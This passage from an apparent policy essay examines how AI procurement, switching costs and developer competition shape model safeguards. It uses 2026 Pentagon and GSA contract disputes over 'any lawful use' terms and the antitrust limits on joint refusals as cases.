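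A bank with the same costs could use the threat of switching to get stronger safeguards. If a rival offered independent security tests worth $2 million a year to the bank, the developer would have to offer something similar or lose the contract. A rule that makes switching easier gives buyers more influence over safeguards, so whether AI becomes safer depends on what they want.

With more developers, a buyer can more easily find one with weak safeguards. If each developer independently has a 30 percent chance of agreeing to some contested use, the chance that at least one agrees is 51 percent with two developers and 88 percent with six. A buyer looking for unusually strong safeguards also benefits from having more developers to choose from. But the people harmed by weak safeguards, such as those under surveillance, often aren't party to the contract and can't bargain.

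The Pentagon is the clearest case of a large buyer asking for fewer limits on how it uses AI. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts and to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military work. In February, Reuters reported that the Pentagon was pressing developers to offer their tools on classified networks without many of the restrictions that apply to ordinary users. Anthropic kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and lost its federal contracts.

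OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it kept control of its technical safeguards and that the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance. A few days later, after criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance. Competition among developers thus helped the Pentagon get broader terms, while pressure from outside the contract encouraged narrower ones.

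High switching costs delayed the Pentagon's departure from Anthropic, which took more than six months, but didn't preserve the company's limits there. Anthropic kept its limits elsewhere because it could afford to lose the government's business. Refusing would have cost much more if many agencies and large firms had adopted the same purchasing terms. Pooling buyers would increase their effect on market concentration, but it would also give whoever wrote the shared terms more power over every developer's safeguards.

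The same question arose for civilian agencies over GSA's contract clause. The March 2026 draft gave the government the right to use a system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The administration's general position is that officials who answer to voters, and not private companies, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Critics feared that the draft would override safeguards that protect the public where laws are absent or out of date.

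The effect of such wording depends on which refusals count as discretionary. A developer may train its model to refuse questions about making pathogens more dangerous, although no law requires it to, and a biodefence agency could have a lawful reason to ask them. If the clause covers that refusal, the developer has to build a less restricted version for the government, and someone could steal or misuse that version. If the clause covers only the written usage policy, the model will still refuse, and the right the agency bought may be of little practical use.

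Developers can't easily protect their limits by agreeing on them, because a joint refusal to sell for certain uses would raise the same antitrust problem as a joint pause. For a pause, Felstead prefers a law that requires every developer to stop at set danger thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A law banning a particular use would work the same way, because a buyer couldn't get around it by switching supplier.

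Purchasing rules could also set a minimum safety standard, at least for government sales. The administration that asked six companies to hire outside auditors could require an audit from every company that sells it a frontier model, including Amazon and others that didn't sign the accord. Agencies could still change suppliers, but they couldn't save money by choosing one that had skipped the audit.
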